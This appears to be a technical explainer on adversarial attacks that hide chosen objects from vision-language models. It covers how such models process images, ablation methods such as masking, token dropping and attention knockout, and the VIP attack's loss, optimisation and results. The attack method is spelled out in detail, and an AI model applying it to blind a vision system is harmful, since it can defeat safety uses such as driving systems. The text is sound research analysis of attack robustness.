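# Hiding objects from vision-language models by suppressing image regions: how the attacks work and how the models respond

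## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what it means to hide an object from it

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes an image and some text and produces text. It can caption a photograph, answer questions about it or transcribe a scanned form. Researchers have shown that they can hide a chosen object from such a model by covering the object, making small changes to the pixels or interfering with the model's internal processing. The model's caption then leaves out, for example, a dog that was plainly in the original photograph.

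A suppression attack hides an object by removing, weakening or blocking the evidence from its part of the image. A re-encoding attack leaves the evidence in place but changes what it represents, usually so that the object resembles its background. After suppression, the model often names an object that was never in the image. Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, attribute this to an abnormal gap that suppression leaves in the model's representation of the image. But the model could also be filling in missing evidence from learned expectations, as VLMs do with unaltered photographs, or the attack could have damaged the rest of the image. Distinguishing these explanations requires some knowledge of how the model turns pixels into a caption.

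### From photograph to caption

Suppose we give a photograph of a dog on a rug beside a sofa to LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM from 2023. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *VIP* that newer VLMs perform better than the ones they attack, and suggest that established benchmarks keep the older ones in use.

The software scales the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels, and the vision encoder divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder is the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. It turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through 24 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). In each layer, every patch's vector picks up information from the others. The result is a sequence of 576 vectors, still one per patch (*Imp*, 2024).

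A language model cannot use these vectors directly, because it works on word embeddings (vectors that stand for words or pieces of words). A connector converts them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, who built the first LLaVA, used a single matrix:

$$H_v = W Z_v$$

Here $Z_v$ contains the encoder's features, and $H_v$ contains the visual tokens, which have the same dimension as the word embeddings. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network for LLaVA-1.5.

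The visual tokens join the tokens of the prompt in one sequence, and the language model (Vicuna, in LLaVA's case) writes the caption a token at a time. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the probability of an answer $X_a$ of length $L$ is

$$p(X_a \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid X_v, X_{\text{instruct}}, X_{a,<i})$$

Each new token depends on the image $X_v$, the instruction and the answer so far. Once the caption mentions a rug and a sofa, those words affect the probability of "dog" or "cat", as do the visual tokens. The description can therefore be influenced by which objects usually appear together, even without an attack.

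### Attention and the residual path

Tokens exchange information through self-attention, in the encoder and in the language model alike. Each layer multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another together set how much the first takes from the second, and the value is what it takes. For all tokens at once:

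$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the sum, so that a token's weights are positive and add up to one. For example, if a rug patch has a score of 2 for itself, 1 for a dog patch and 0 for a sofa patch, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If an attacker makes the dog's score very low (attention knockout sets it to minus infinity), the weights become 0.88, 0 and 0.12. Blocking one token therefore also increases the weights of the others.

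Attention does not replace a token's vector. The layer adds the attention output $o_i$ to the vector that was already there, and then does the same with the output of a small feed-forward network. Leaving out the normalisation steps:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + o_i^{(l)}, \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{FFN}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

The first term in each sum is the residual path, which carries a token's own content forward whatever the attention weights are. This makes an object harder to hide. Even if every other token stops taking information from the dog's patches, the dog's own tokens still carry its content through the encoder, and LLaVA passes those tokens to the language model.

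It is less clear how deep into the encoder a token still represents its own patch. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues averaged the attention maps of BLIP-2's image encoder over 1,000 ordinary images. Tokens attended mostly to themselves and their neighbours up to about the 24th layer, after which this pattern disappeared. The researchers hypothesize that the deeper vectors mix information from many patches. This evidence is indirect, because an attention map shows only where a token's new information comes from, and the residual path may still preserve what the token held before.

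### Two kinds of connector

LLaVA's connector preserves the patch grid, so the tokens for a dog are those at the positions of the patches it occupies. A researcher can find these tokens in the language model's input and delete them.

BLIP-2 (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) has no such positions. It puts a second transformer, the Q-Former, between the encoder and the language model. The Q-Former starts from 32 learned query vectors, which are the same for every image. These exchange information with one another through self-attention and take information from the encoder's features through cross-attention, where the Q-Former supplies the queries and the image features supply the keys and values. A linear layer projects the 32 outputs to the size of word embeddings, and the model places them before the prompt.

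In Li and colleagues' example, a CLIP encoder at 224 pixels produces 257 feature vectors of 1,024 numbers each (256 for patches and one, called CLS, for the whole image). The Q-Former reduces these to 32 vectors of 768 numbers, about a tenth as much data. Training pushes the queries to keep the visual information most relevant to the accompanying text. Each query can draw on every patch, so no output is reserved for the dog, and several may contain information about it. InstructBLIP, a later model with the same basic design, also feeds the user's instruction into the Q-Former, so the information it passes on can depend on the question.

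Guesmi and Shafique state that Q-Former tokens "discard spatial correspondence", and they attack BLIP-2 at the encoder, before the Q-Former, for that reason. They and Brachemi Meftah and colleagues attack the same three models:

| Model | Vision encoder and input size | Connector | What the language model receives | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP, 336 pixels | Two-layer network | One token per patch, 576 in all | Vicuna 7B |
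| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP, 224 pixels | Q-Former | 32 query outputs with no fixed location | Flan-T5 XL |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP, 224 pixels | Q-Former that also takes the instruction | Query outputs with no fixed location | Vicuna 7B |

### Perturbations, budgets and regions

An adversarial perturbation is a change $\delta$ that an attacker computes and adds to an image to make a model's output wrong in a chosen way. The perturbation budget limits the size of this change, most often through an L-infinity bound, $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, which caps the change to any single pixel value but lets every pixel change at once. With $\epsilon = 16/255$, no colour value changes by more than 16 of its 255 steps. Guesmi and Shafique allow $\epsilon = 0.2$, or 51 steps, a large budget that can leave visible traces in flat areas such as sky or a plain wall.

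To find $\delta$, the attacker needs a loss, a number that falls as the model's internal state approaches the one the attacker wants. The attacker runs the image through the model, computes how the loss would change with each pixel, adjusts the pixels slightly to lower it, trims the total change to fit the budget and repeats, often hundreds of times, while the model's weights stay fixed. This requires white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the weights and can compute gradients through them. Access to the vision encoder alone can be enough, since both groups optimise against the encoder without using the language model. Many VLMs use variants of the same public CLIP encoder, which makes this access easier to get.

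The attacker also has to specify the region of interest (ROI), the part of the image that holds the object to be hidden. This is usually a bounding box from a human annotator or an object detector. Software then lists the patches that fall within it. If the dog's box in the 336-pixel photograph runs from pixel 84 to 196 across and from 112 to 252 down, it covers 8 columns and 10 rows of patches, or 80 of the 576 tokens. In the ImageNet pictures that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues use, the box takes up more than 60 per cent of the image on average, leaving little of the scene to preserve.

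The literature describes two motives for hiding an object from a VLM, privacy and evasion. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues want people to be able to share a photograph with a limited circle without a VLM extracting anything from its sensitive part. *Less Is More* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates evasion with a driving system that loses a critical visual cue and gives an unsafe "Yes".

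### Three criteria for concealment

Guesmi and Shafique set three conditions for hiding an object: the model doesn't report it, still describes the rest of the scene, and says nothing false because of the attack. The first condition isn't enough on its own, because a model that outputs nothing would meet it. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues judge success on only the first two. They ask the model whether the object is in the image, and they compare the captions and image features from before and after the attack. If the attack makes the model report a dog as a cat, this error counts against the attack only to the extent that it lowers a similarity score.

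Guesmi and Shafique compare the objects named in two captions, one for the clean image and one for the attacked image. Suppose an attack is meant to hide a dog. The first caption names a dog, a rug, a sofa and a lamp, and the second names a rug, a sofa and a cat. The second caption omits the dog, so concealment succeeds. Two of the four original objects remain, so the preservation score is 0.5. The cat is new, so a separate detector checks whether the image contains one. If it finds no cat, the hallucination rate is one in three.

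The original objects include the target, so even a perfect attack on this photograph would score 0.75 for preservation. Only objects absent from the clean caption can count as hallucinations, so the rate for an unattacked image is zero by definition, even if the clean caption names objects that aren't in the image.

Whether an attack meets the first criterion also depends on the test. Captions often leave things out, so a caption that omits a dog is weak evidence that the model failed to detect it. Answering "no" when asked whether the image contains a dog is stronger evidence, provided the model doesn't answer "no" to every question.

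### Yes/no questions and caption checks

Researchers studied object hallucination, in which a model states that an object is present when it is not in the image, well before anyone tried to hide objects from VLMs. The attack papers also use the two standard measures of hallucination, though these fit the attacks imperfectly.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), a set of questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". Half of the questions are about objects in the image and half are about absent ones. POPE has three versions, which choose the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or, in the "adversarial" version, from objects that often occur together with what is in the picture. POPE now has 27,000 questions on images from three datasets,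 according to *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025).

The even split matters because early VLMs said yes to nearly everything. On the random version, Li and colleagues found that the original LLaVA answered yes 95 per cent of the time and was right 54 per cent of the time. MultiModal-GPT recognised every object that was present but had an accuracy of only 50 per cent, and it still earned an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 67. Other splits favour the opposite bias. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) adds a test with three absent objects for each present one, on which a model that always answered no would be right 75 per cent of the time. An attack that only made a model more likely to answer no would appear to have hidden the object unless the tester also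 asked about the sofa.

POPE also gives a first indication of how much expectation drives errors. Liu and colleagues report F1 scores for models related to the three in the table above. LLaVA-1.5 7B falls from 87.3 on random questions to 84.2 on adversarial ones, a 14-billion-parameter BLIP-2 from 89.6 to 80.9, and an InstructBLIP of the same size from 87.7 to 72. If InstructBLIP relies this heavily on which objects usually appear together when the image is intact, it probably also does so when part of the image is missing.

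CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) checks free descriptions instead. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it in two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{|\{\text{hallucinated objects}\}|}{|\{\text{all objects mentioned}\}|}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{|\{\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}\}|}{|\{\text{all sentences}\}|}$$

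The method uses a list of synonyms to match the words of a caption to the 80 object categories of the COCO image collection. It then compares the objects it finds with those in human annotations and human captions of the same image. One captioning model described a woman on a cell phone as "sitting on a bench" when there was no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is not in the image, so the caption scores 0.33 on the first measure and 1 on the second.

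Shorter captions tend to score better on CHAIR. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the share of captions with an invented object rose from 32.7 to 62.7 per cent, while InstructBLIP, whose captions averaged fewer than nine words, stayed below 4 per cent. For this reason, *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the real objects that the caption mentions. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) requests a detailed description of up to 512 tokens, which leaves far more room for error than a one-line caption. When an attack hides a dog, the annotations still list it, so a caption that names the dog counts as correct even though the attack has failed. CHAIR also doesn't count an invented chandelier, because COCO has no such category.

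Studies using these measures had already linked invented objects in ordinary photographs to learned expectations. Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioning errors with the predictions of two models, one given only the preceding words and the other only the image. For a plate of broccoli, the text-only model's first guess was the false word "fork", which was absent from the image-only model's predictions. Captioners that hallucinated more made more errors of this kind. Li and colleagues later found that around half of the objects that four VLMs invented in COCO images were among the ten most frequent in the collection. An object that appears in a caption after an attack may therefore partly reflect the model's existing tendencies, so the baseline for comparison is the rate at which the model invents objects for the clean image.

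## Where the evidence can be cut: pixels, tokens, attention and values

Masking pixels, zeroing features and blocking attention leave the model in quite different states, though Guesmi and Shafique treat them all as creating the same kind of "gap". Someone could hide the dog in the example photograph by painting over it, overwriting its 80 visual tokens, deleting those tokens, stopping other tokens from attending to them, or shrinking the vectors that attention collects from them. Afterwards the dog's position may hold a grey patch, a vector of zeros, an average vector, intact tokens that no other tokens attend to, or no token at all.

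### Covering or blurring the pixels

Anyone with an image editor can paint a grey box over the dog, without access to the model. The encoder divides every picture into the same number of patches, so LLaVA's language model still receives 576 visual tokens, but 80 of them now represent a flat grey area with hard edges.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and gave the results to ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier (a network that slides small filters over the whole image). Its answers drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The answers changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, and once a quarter of the photograph was black, the new answers were mostly unrelated to the original class. The network seems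 to have been classifying the mask, since a pattern of black squares resembles a crossword puzzle.

The researchers then retrained the network on photographs with half of the patches blacked out, and it changed its answers much less often. The covered test images held the same information before and after retraining, so much of the original damage probably came from the unfamiliar black squares rather than the lost evidence. This supports the idea that an abnormal gap can cause errors, but the network was a classifier with no language model. Vision transformers, which the VLMs in this literature use as encoders, were much less affected by the same black squares.

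Covering image regions with the dataset's mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for each pixel gave results similar to those for black. A Gaussian blur caused less bias but also hid less. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell the class of an image after blurring all of it.

The outline of the cover matters too. Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, compare a black mask over the object's own pixels with a black box over its whole bounding box. A dog-shaped mask hides the fur and the face but leaves the silhouette. The same researchers also weaken whole images by mixing the image $I$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

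$$\tilde{I} = (1-\alpha)I + \alpha\epsilon$$

At $\alpha = 0.75$, one of their settings, a quarter-strength copy of the photograph is still there under the noise.

A blank area can also attract attention, so there is no reason to assume that a model ignores a region because it contains nothing. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision–Language Models* that the language model in a VLM often gives inflated attention to padding, the blank strips that software adds around an image to fit the required shape. They relate this to attention sinks, which are tokens that have no meaning (such as the marker at the start of a text) but collect large attention weights. Padding lies at the edge of the image, and a grey box in the middle may behave differently.

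Covers also have a practical drawback for privacy because they hide the object from people. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues accept blurring and masking for fully private images but consider them impractical when a limited group should still be able to understand the picture.

### Overwriting tokens with zeros or an average

Someone who runs the model can leave the photograph alone and change the vectors the model computes from it. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that transformers have no null value, so any ablation (the removal of a component to measure its effect), including setting vectors to zero, puts something in place of what it removes. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) likewise calls zero an arbitrary value, with no reason to expect it to be neutral.

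LLaVA's language model, Vicuna, belongs to the LLaMA family, whose attention and normalisation layers have no bias terms, so a token of zeros has a query, key and value of zero in the first layer. The zero key gives a score of 0, which still produces a positive attention weight. In the earlier example, a rug patch had scores of 2 for itself, 1 for a dog patch and 0 for a sofa patch. Zeroing the dog's key lowers its weight from 0.24 to 0.11, and because the dog's value is also zero, that share of the rug patch's attention adds nothing to its output. The zero query scores 0 against every token, so the dog's position takes in an equal blend of everything up to that point in the sequence and is no longer zero after one layer.

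Interpretability researchers, who ablate attention heads and feed-forward networks more often than whole tokens, consider zeroing aggressive. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that every component adds its output to the same residual path, so zeroing even an irrelevant one can give later layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. Replacing a component's output with its average is less disruptive because it preserves what the component usually contributes.

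The choice of replacement values can greatly change a result. *Through the Looking Glass* reports a test that kept only the components linked to a language model's prediction and replaced all the others. The model still made the same prediction in 33 per cent of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3 per cent when they were values from another input. Zeros preserved the prediction more often because they also removed the components that lowered its score. Something similar could happen when an attack hides a dog by deleting its tokens. Those tokens support "dog" but presumably also count against "cat", so deleting them might cause a cat to appear in the caption.

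For VLMs, *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) uses mean replacement instead. It overwrites every token at the object's position with the same vector $\bar{e}$, the average visual token over 50,000 ImageNet images, and leaves the other tokens unchanged. Neo and colleagues chose an average to preserve the norm (length) of visual tokens, which is usually much larger than that of word tokens. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses an ImageNet average, to remove what is specific to the image while keeping the usual statistics.

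However, an average token may not be typical, because averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. For example, (3, 4) and (3, −4) both have a length of 5, but their average, (3, 0), has a length of 3. So $\bar{e}$ is close to the usual length only if visual tokens point in similar directions. A block of 80 identical tokens is also unusual in a photograph, even if each token looks typical on its own.

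An average also leaves some information in place, because it removes only what varies across the reference data (*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, 2024). The result therefore depends on which data the researcher averages. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes a separate average for each token position, over 20,000 samples. In photographs, such an average would retain some information about skies tending to be at the top, whereas Neo and colleagues' single average would not. Another option is resampling, which takes the vector from a different input. This gives an ordinary vector, but a vector taken from a patch of a bus adds information about a bus.

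### Dropping tokens

A transformer can process a sequence of any length up to its limit, so researchers can also delete the dog's tokens without replacing them. Jain and colleagues did this with vision transformers. They divided the image into patches, gave each patch its position code, and then removed the unwanted tokens, so the remaining ones entered the attention layers with their original codes. The model's answers were more stable than when the researchers blacked out the same patches, and when an answer changed, the new one was usually still related to the original class.

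Deleting the dog's tokens leaves a small trace, but no grey patch or unusual vector in their place. Either some position numbers are missing or, if the software renumbers the tokens, the remaining parts of the picture are closer together in the sequence.

How much information a deletion removes depends on when it happens. Jain and colleagues removed patches before any attention layer had run, so no other token could have picked up their content. Lan and colleagues delete tokens between the encoder and the language model, and they acknowledge that attention in the encoder may already have mixed information across patches. Deleting the dog's 80 tokens may therefore leave some information about the dog in the rug's tokens. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) deletes all the image tokens partway through the language model, keeping only the text tokens from a chosen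 layer onwards. By then the text tokens have had several layers to collect visual information, and later deletion keeps the output closer to that of the full model.

### Blocking attention

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, introduced attention knockout to study how text-only models complete phrases such as "Beats Music is owned by". Self-attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so blocking it between two positions shows whether the answer depends on that connection. The method uses a mask $M$, which the model adds to the attention scores before the softmax:

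$$A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right), \qquad M_{rc} = -\infty$$

Here $r$ is the token that must not take information from token $c$. The mask has the same entry in every attention head of the layer, and since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the attention weight from $r$ to $c$ is exactly zero. Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") across nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 and five of GPT-J. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent.

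*Back to the Question* (2026) applies the method to VLMs and notes that it leaves the model's parameters and all other attention connections unchanged. But the weights on those connections still rise, as in the rug example, because the softmax renormalises them.

Because of the residual path, a dog token still carries its information when the final position can't attend to it, and the question tokens may take in that information before or after the block. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, found that VLMs can use such indirect routes when the direct one is blocked. Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, keep the keys and values that the model has already computed when they apply a knockout, and they warn that unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the image information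 is absent or unused.

A knockout is equivalent to dropping the dog's tokens only if it stops every other token from attending to them in every layer of the language model. The other tokens must also keep their position numbers when the dog's tokens are dropped. If the knockout covers only some layers or some tokens, the model can still get information about the dog through the rest.

### Shrinking the values

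A dog token can receive plenty of attention and still contribute almost nothing if its value vector is tiny. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) uses value zeroing to measure how much each word in a sentence contributes to the others. The method sets $v_j \leftarrow 0$ for token $j$ in every head and leaves the queries and keys alone, so the attention weights don't change and the token keeps its identity within the layer. Deleting or altering the input vector would also change the token's query and key, which would redistribute attention and make the token's contribution harder to isolate.

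Value zeroing reduces the total contribution, whereas a knockout redistributes the lost share to the other tokens. However, a large weight on a small vector is not in itself abnormal. *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers* (2023) cites earlier work by Kobayashi and colleagues, who found the same combination in unaltered text models, particularly for frequent words that carry little information.

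### A worked example

A single attention head is enough to compare these operations. The numbers here are invented for illustration and come from no experiment. Suppose that a token gives weights of 0.3 and 0.3 to two object tokens and 0.2 and 0.2 to two background tokens. Each value is a single number, 10 and 10 for the object and 2 and 4 for the background, and the residual path holds the same number for each token. The clean output is

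$$0.3 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 4 = 7.2$$

We assume that the attention weights stay fixed, except under knockout and dropping, which remove the object's weights. Real replacements would change the keys, and therefore the weights.

| Operation | Output of the head | Content left at each object position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 10 |
| Object values set to zero | 1.2 | 10 |
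| Object tokens set to zero | 1.2 | 0 |
| Object tokens replaced by a dataset mean of 5 | 4.2 | 5 |
| Attention knockout | 3.0 | 10 |
| Object tokens dropped | 3.0 | No token |
| Object re-encoded to the background mean of 3 | 3.0 | 3 |

Zeroing the object's values leaves only the background's contribution of 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which is smaller than any output the background could give if it had all the attention weight. Knockout raises the two background weights from 0.2 to 0.5, so the output becomes the average of the background values, 3.0. Re-encoding also gives 3.0, but all four tokens keep their weights and the object's tokens now each have a value of 3.

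The agreement between knockout and re-encoding depends on the numbers. Let $w$ be the total weight on the object and $b$ the average of the background values, weighted by attention. Knockout gives $b$, whereas replacing the object's values with some number $r$ gives

$$wr + (1-w)b$$

Knockout and re-encoding give the same result only if $r = b$. With background weights of 0.1 and 0.3 instead of 0.2 and 0.2, $b$ would be 3.5. Knockout would then give 3.5, and re-encoding to the plain background mean of 3 would give 3.2.

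Even where the two operations give the same output at one layer, they can give different outputs at the next. Suppose the knockout covers only one layer and the next layer uses the original weights. Ignoring what the first layer has added to each token, the next head outputs 7.2 after the knockout, because the object's tokens still hold 10 on the residual path. After re-encoding, it outputs 3.0 again. An attack can therefore look successful in the attention maps of the layers it targets while information about the object remains available to later layers.

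### What an attacker can do with pixels alone

Editing tokens (zeroing, replacing or dropping them), attention knockout and value zeroing all require control of the running model, so they are tools for experimenters or whoever operates the system. Someone who only uploads a photograph has to approximate them by changing pixels. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues search for a perturbation that reduces both attention and values for the patches in the ROI. Guesmi and Shafique change pixels to push the ROI's tokens towards the background.

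A perturbation can come close to an attention knockout but cannot reproduce it exactly, because softmax weights are always positive for finite scores. In the rug example, lowering the dog's score from 1 to −5 would leave the dog a weight of only 0.0008. The bigger problem is that perturbations are imprecise. An experimenter can change one attention connection or one value vector without changing anything else in that layer, but a patch's pixels determine its query, key, value and content on the residual path, and attention then spreads the effects to neighbouring patches. A perturbation that lowers attention to the dog may therefore also change how the model represents the dog or the rug.

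Changing an image's pixels can't make LLaVA-1.5 drop tokens, because its encoder turns every image into 576 tokens. Some other VLMs discard visual tokens to save computation, and an attacker can try to influence which tokens they discard.

"Gap" can therefore refer to several internal states, and the three explanations for invented objects lead to different predictions about them. If an abnormal vector causes the hallucinations, zeroing should produce more of them than mean replacement, and dropping should produce few, since it leaves no vector behind. If the model fills in what it expects from context, an object should appear whenever the rest of the scene suggests it, even when the dog's tokens have been removed without a placeholder or made to resemble the rug's. If the attack has damaged the rest of the image, the errors should track changes in the background tokens. Deleting the dog's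 tokens after the encoder leaves the other visual tokens entering the language model unchanged, so background damage cannot explain any objects invented in that case.

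## Image perturbations that suppress a chosen region

VIP (Visual Information Protection), an attack by Brachemi Meftah and colleagues, changes a photograph's pixels so that the vision encoder takes as little information as possible from the patches containing a chosen object. It reduces both tokens' attention to those patches and the length of their value vectors. For about 90 to 98 per cent of the attacked test images, three older VLMs answered that the object was absent. The evidence that the attack leaves information from the rest of the picture intact is much weaker.

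### The loss

For an encoder with $H$ attention heads per layer, VIP minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{l=1}^{L_{\max}} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \left( \sum_{i \in S_I} \sum_{j \in S_{ROI}} A^{(l,h)}_{ij} + \lambda_v \sum_{j \in S_{ROI}} \left\| V^{(l,h)}_j \right\|_2 \right)$$

Here $S_I$ is the set of all tokens, including CLS, and $S_{ROI}$ is the set of tokens for patches in the ROI. $A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, and $V_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. The sums run over every head in the first $L_{\max}$ layers.

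In the example photograph, the dog covers 80 of LLaVA's 576 patches, and the CLS token brings the total to 577 tokens. If every token in a single attention head spread its attention evenly, each would give 80/577 of it to the dog, and the attention term for that head would equal 80. The term approaches zero only when almost no token attends to the dog and the attention goes to the rest of the picture instead.

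The dog's patches are among the 577 tokens, so the loss also falls when those patches stop attending to one another. They then collect information mostly from the rug and the sofa, which is part of the goal of a re-encoding attack. The residual path still carries the patches' original content.

The value term adds up the lengths of the dog's value vectors, with a weight $\lambda_v$ of 1 in the main experiments. (The printed equation applies the norm to each entry of the vector, while the pseudocode uses the length of the whole vector, as here.)

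Brachemi Meftah and colleagues start from a broader objective: the model's outputs should stay close to those for the clean image and move away from any description of the hidden object. The loss they minimise has no term for either goal, so nothing in it protects the background. They expect the background to be preserved because they target only the attention paid to the ROI. But the pseudocode lets the perturbation change pixels anywhere in the photograph, and any change to a patch can affect its neighbours.

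### The optimisation loop

The run begins with the clean photograph and a perturbation $\delta$ of zero. At each step, the software clips the attacked image to the valid range of pixel values and computes the loss from the attention weights and value vectors in the first $L_{\max}$ layers. In the pseudocode, each pixel value then moves by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the loss:

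$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{\delta_t}\mathcal{L})$$

The experiments used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel value, with a learning rate of 0.001. A run lasts at most 1,500 steps. The software checks progress every 100 steps and ends the run once the model no longer detects the object or the run has stopped improving. Runs took an average of 67 seconds for BLIP-2, 117 for InstructBLIP and 248 for LLaVA.

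Computing the gradients requires only a copy of the encoder, but the attack as the researchers ran it presumably also needs the VLM's answers, to test whether the model still detects the object.

The test images were 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set in which the model detected the object before the attack. The annotated bounding boxes were used as the regions of interest and covered an average of 62 per cent of the picture for LLaVA and 63 per cent for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. The loss used only the first layer of the encoder for LLaVA, but the first 24 layers for the other two models. The main experiments did not limit the size of the perturbation.

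### Detection and similarity

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues measured detection by asking each model "Is there any [label] in the image?", where [label] is the object's name. They chose a yes/no question because earlier work had found VLMs harder to fool on yes/no questions than on open prompts. After the attack, LLaVA still detected the object in 1.7 per cent of images, BLIP-2 in 6.1 per cent and InstructBLIP in 10.5 per cent.

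Two scores measure how much the photograph changed visibly. SSIM (Structural Similarity Index Measure) compares small windows of the two pictures, $x$ and $y$:

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2)}$$

The means $\mu$ measure brightness and the variances $\sigma^2$ measure contrast. The covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ measures how closely the light and dark areas of the two pictures match, and the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by very small numbers. Identical pictures score 1. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) instead compares the features that a neural network computes from the two pictures, weighted to match human judgements of similarity. It is a distance, so identical pictures score 0.

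VIP's images averaged 0.769 on SSIM for LLaVA, 0.893 for BLIP-2 and 0.864 for InstructBLIP.

The researchers compared the captions for clean and attacked images using sentence encoders, which turn sentences with similar meanings into vectors that point in similar directions. With the encoder SBERT, the cosine of the angle between the two captions' vectors, called their cosine similarity, averaged 0.510 for LLaVA and 0.302 for both BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. Two other encoders, USE and MPNet, gave averages between 0.30 and 0.50. The cosine similarity between the image encoder's features before and after the attack was also low, at 0.480 for LLaVA, 0.288 for BLIP-2 and 0.280 for InstructBLIP.

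These figures are hard to interpret without a reference value. If the attack hides a hen that fills 60 per cent of the picture, a perfect caption of the rest would mention only grass and a fence, so it would not closely resemble "a hen standing in the grass". A similarity of 0.302 could therefore mean that the attack hid the hen cleanly or that it badly damaged the image. A caption of the same photograph with the hen edited out would have been a useful reference.

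The researchers also computed these similarities only for images in which the object went undetected. This prevents failed attacks from raising the score, but the averages for different attacks then cover different images, and a stronger attack's average includes more of the difficult ones.

### Attention, values or both

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues also ran the attack with each term of the loss on its own:

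| Model | What the loss reduces | Detection | SSIM | LPIPS | Caption similarity (SBERT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention | 7.0% | 0.818 | 0.125 | 0.467 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Values | 58.3% | 0.665 | 0.338 | 0.732 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Both | 1.7% | 0.769 | 0.184 | 0.510 |
| BLIP-2 | Attention | 14.1% | 0.895 | 0.093 | 0.183 |
| BLIP-2 | Values | 10.65% | 0.893 | 0.096 | 0.304 |
| BLIP-2 | Both | 6.1% | 0.893 | 0.097 | 0.302 |
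| InstructBLIP | Attention | 28.6% | 0.838 | 0.152 | 0.197 |
| InstructBLIP | Values | 10.6% | 0.864 | 0.127 | 0.304 |
| InstructBLIP | Both | 10.5% | 0.864 | 0.127 | 0.302 |

On InstructBLIP, the value term accounts for nearly all of the attack's effect. Raising $\lambda_v$ from 0 to 0.1 cuts detection from 28.6 to 10.1 per cent, and it stays between 10 and 12 per cent for every weight up to 5. The researchers suggest that the value term has much larger gradients, probably because of the softmax. This is plausible because a softmax weight $a$ changes at a rate of only $a(1-a)$ as its score changes. With BLIP-2's 257 image tokens, a typical weight is about 0.004, so even a large change in the score barely changes the weight.

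The results suggest that the attention term matters more in BLIP-2, but the figure for values alone is doubtful. No whole number of images out of 1,000 gives that percentage. The figure also fits poorly with the results for $\lambda_v = 5$, where the value term dominates and detection is still only 6.2 per cent.

Captions stayed closer to the originals on all three models when the value term removed still more of the object's contribution. On BLIP-2, similarity rose from 0.183 to 0.302, with almost no difference in how visible the perturbation was. If a gap were the main reason for bad captions, we would expect removing more to make them worse. This is only mild evidence against the gap explanation, because caption similarity does not count invented objects.

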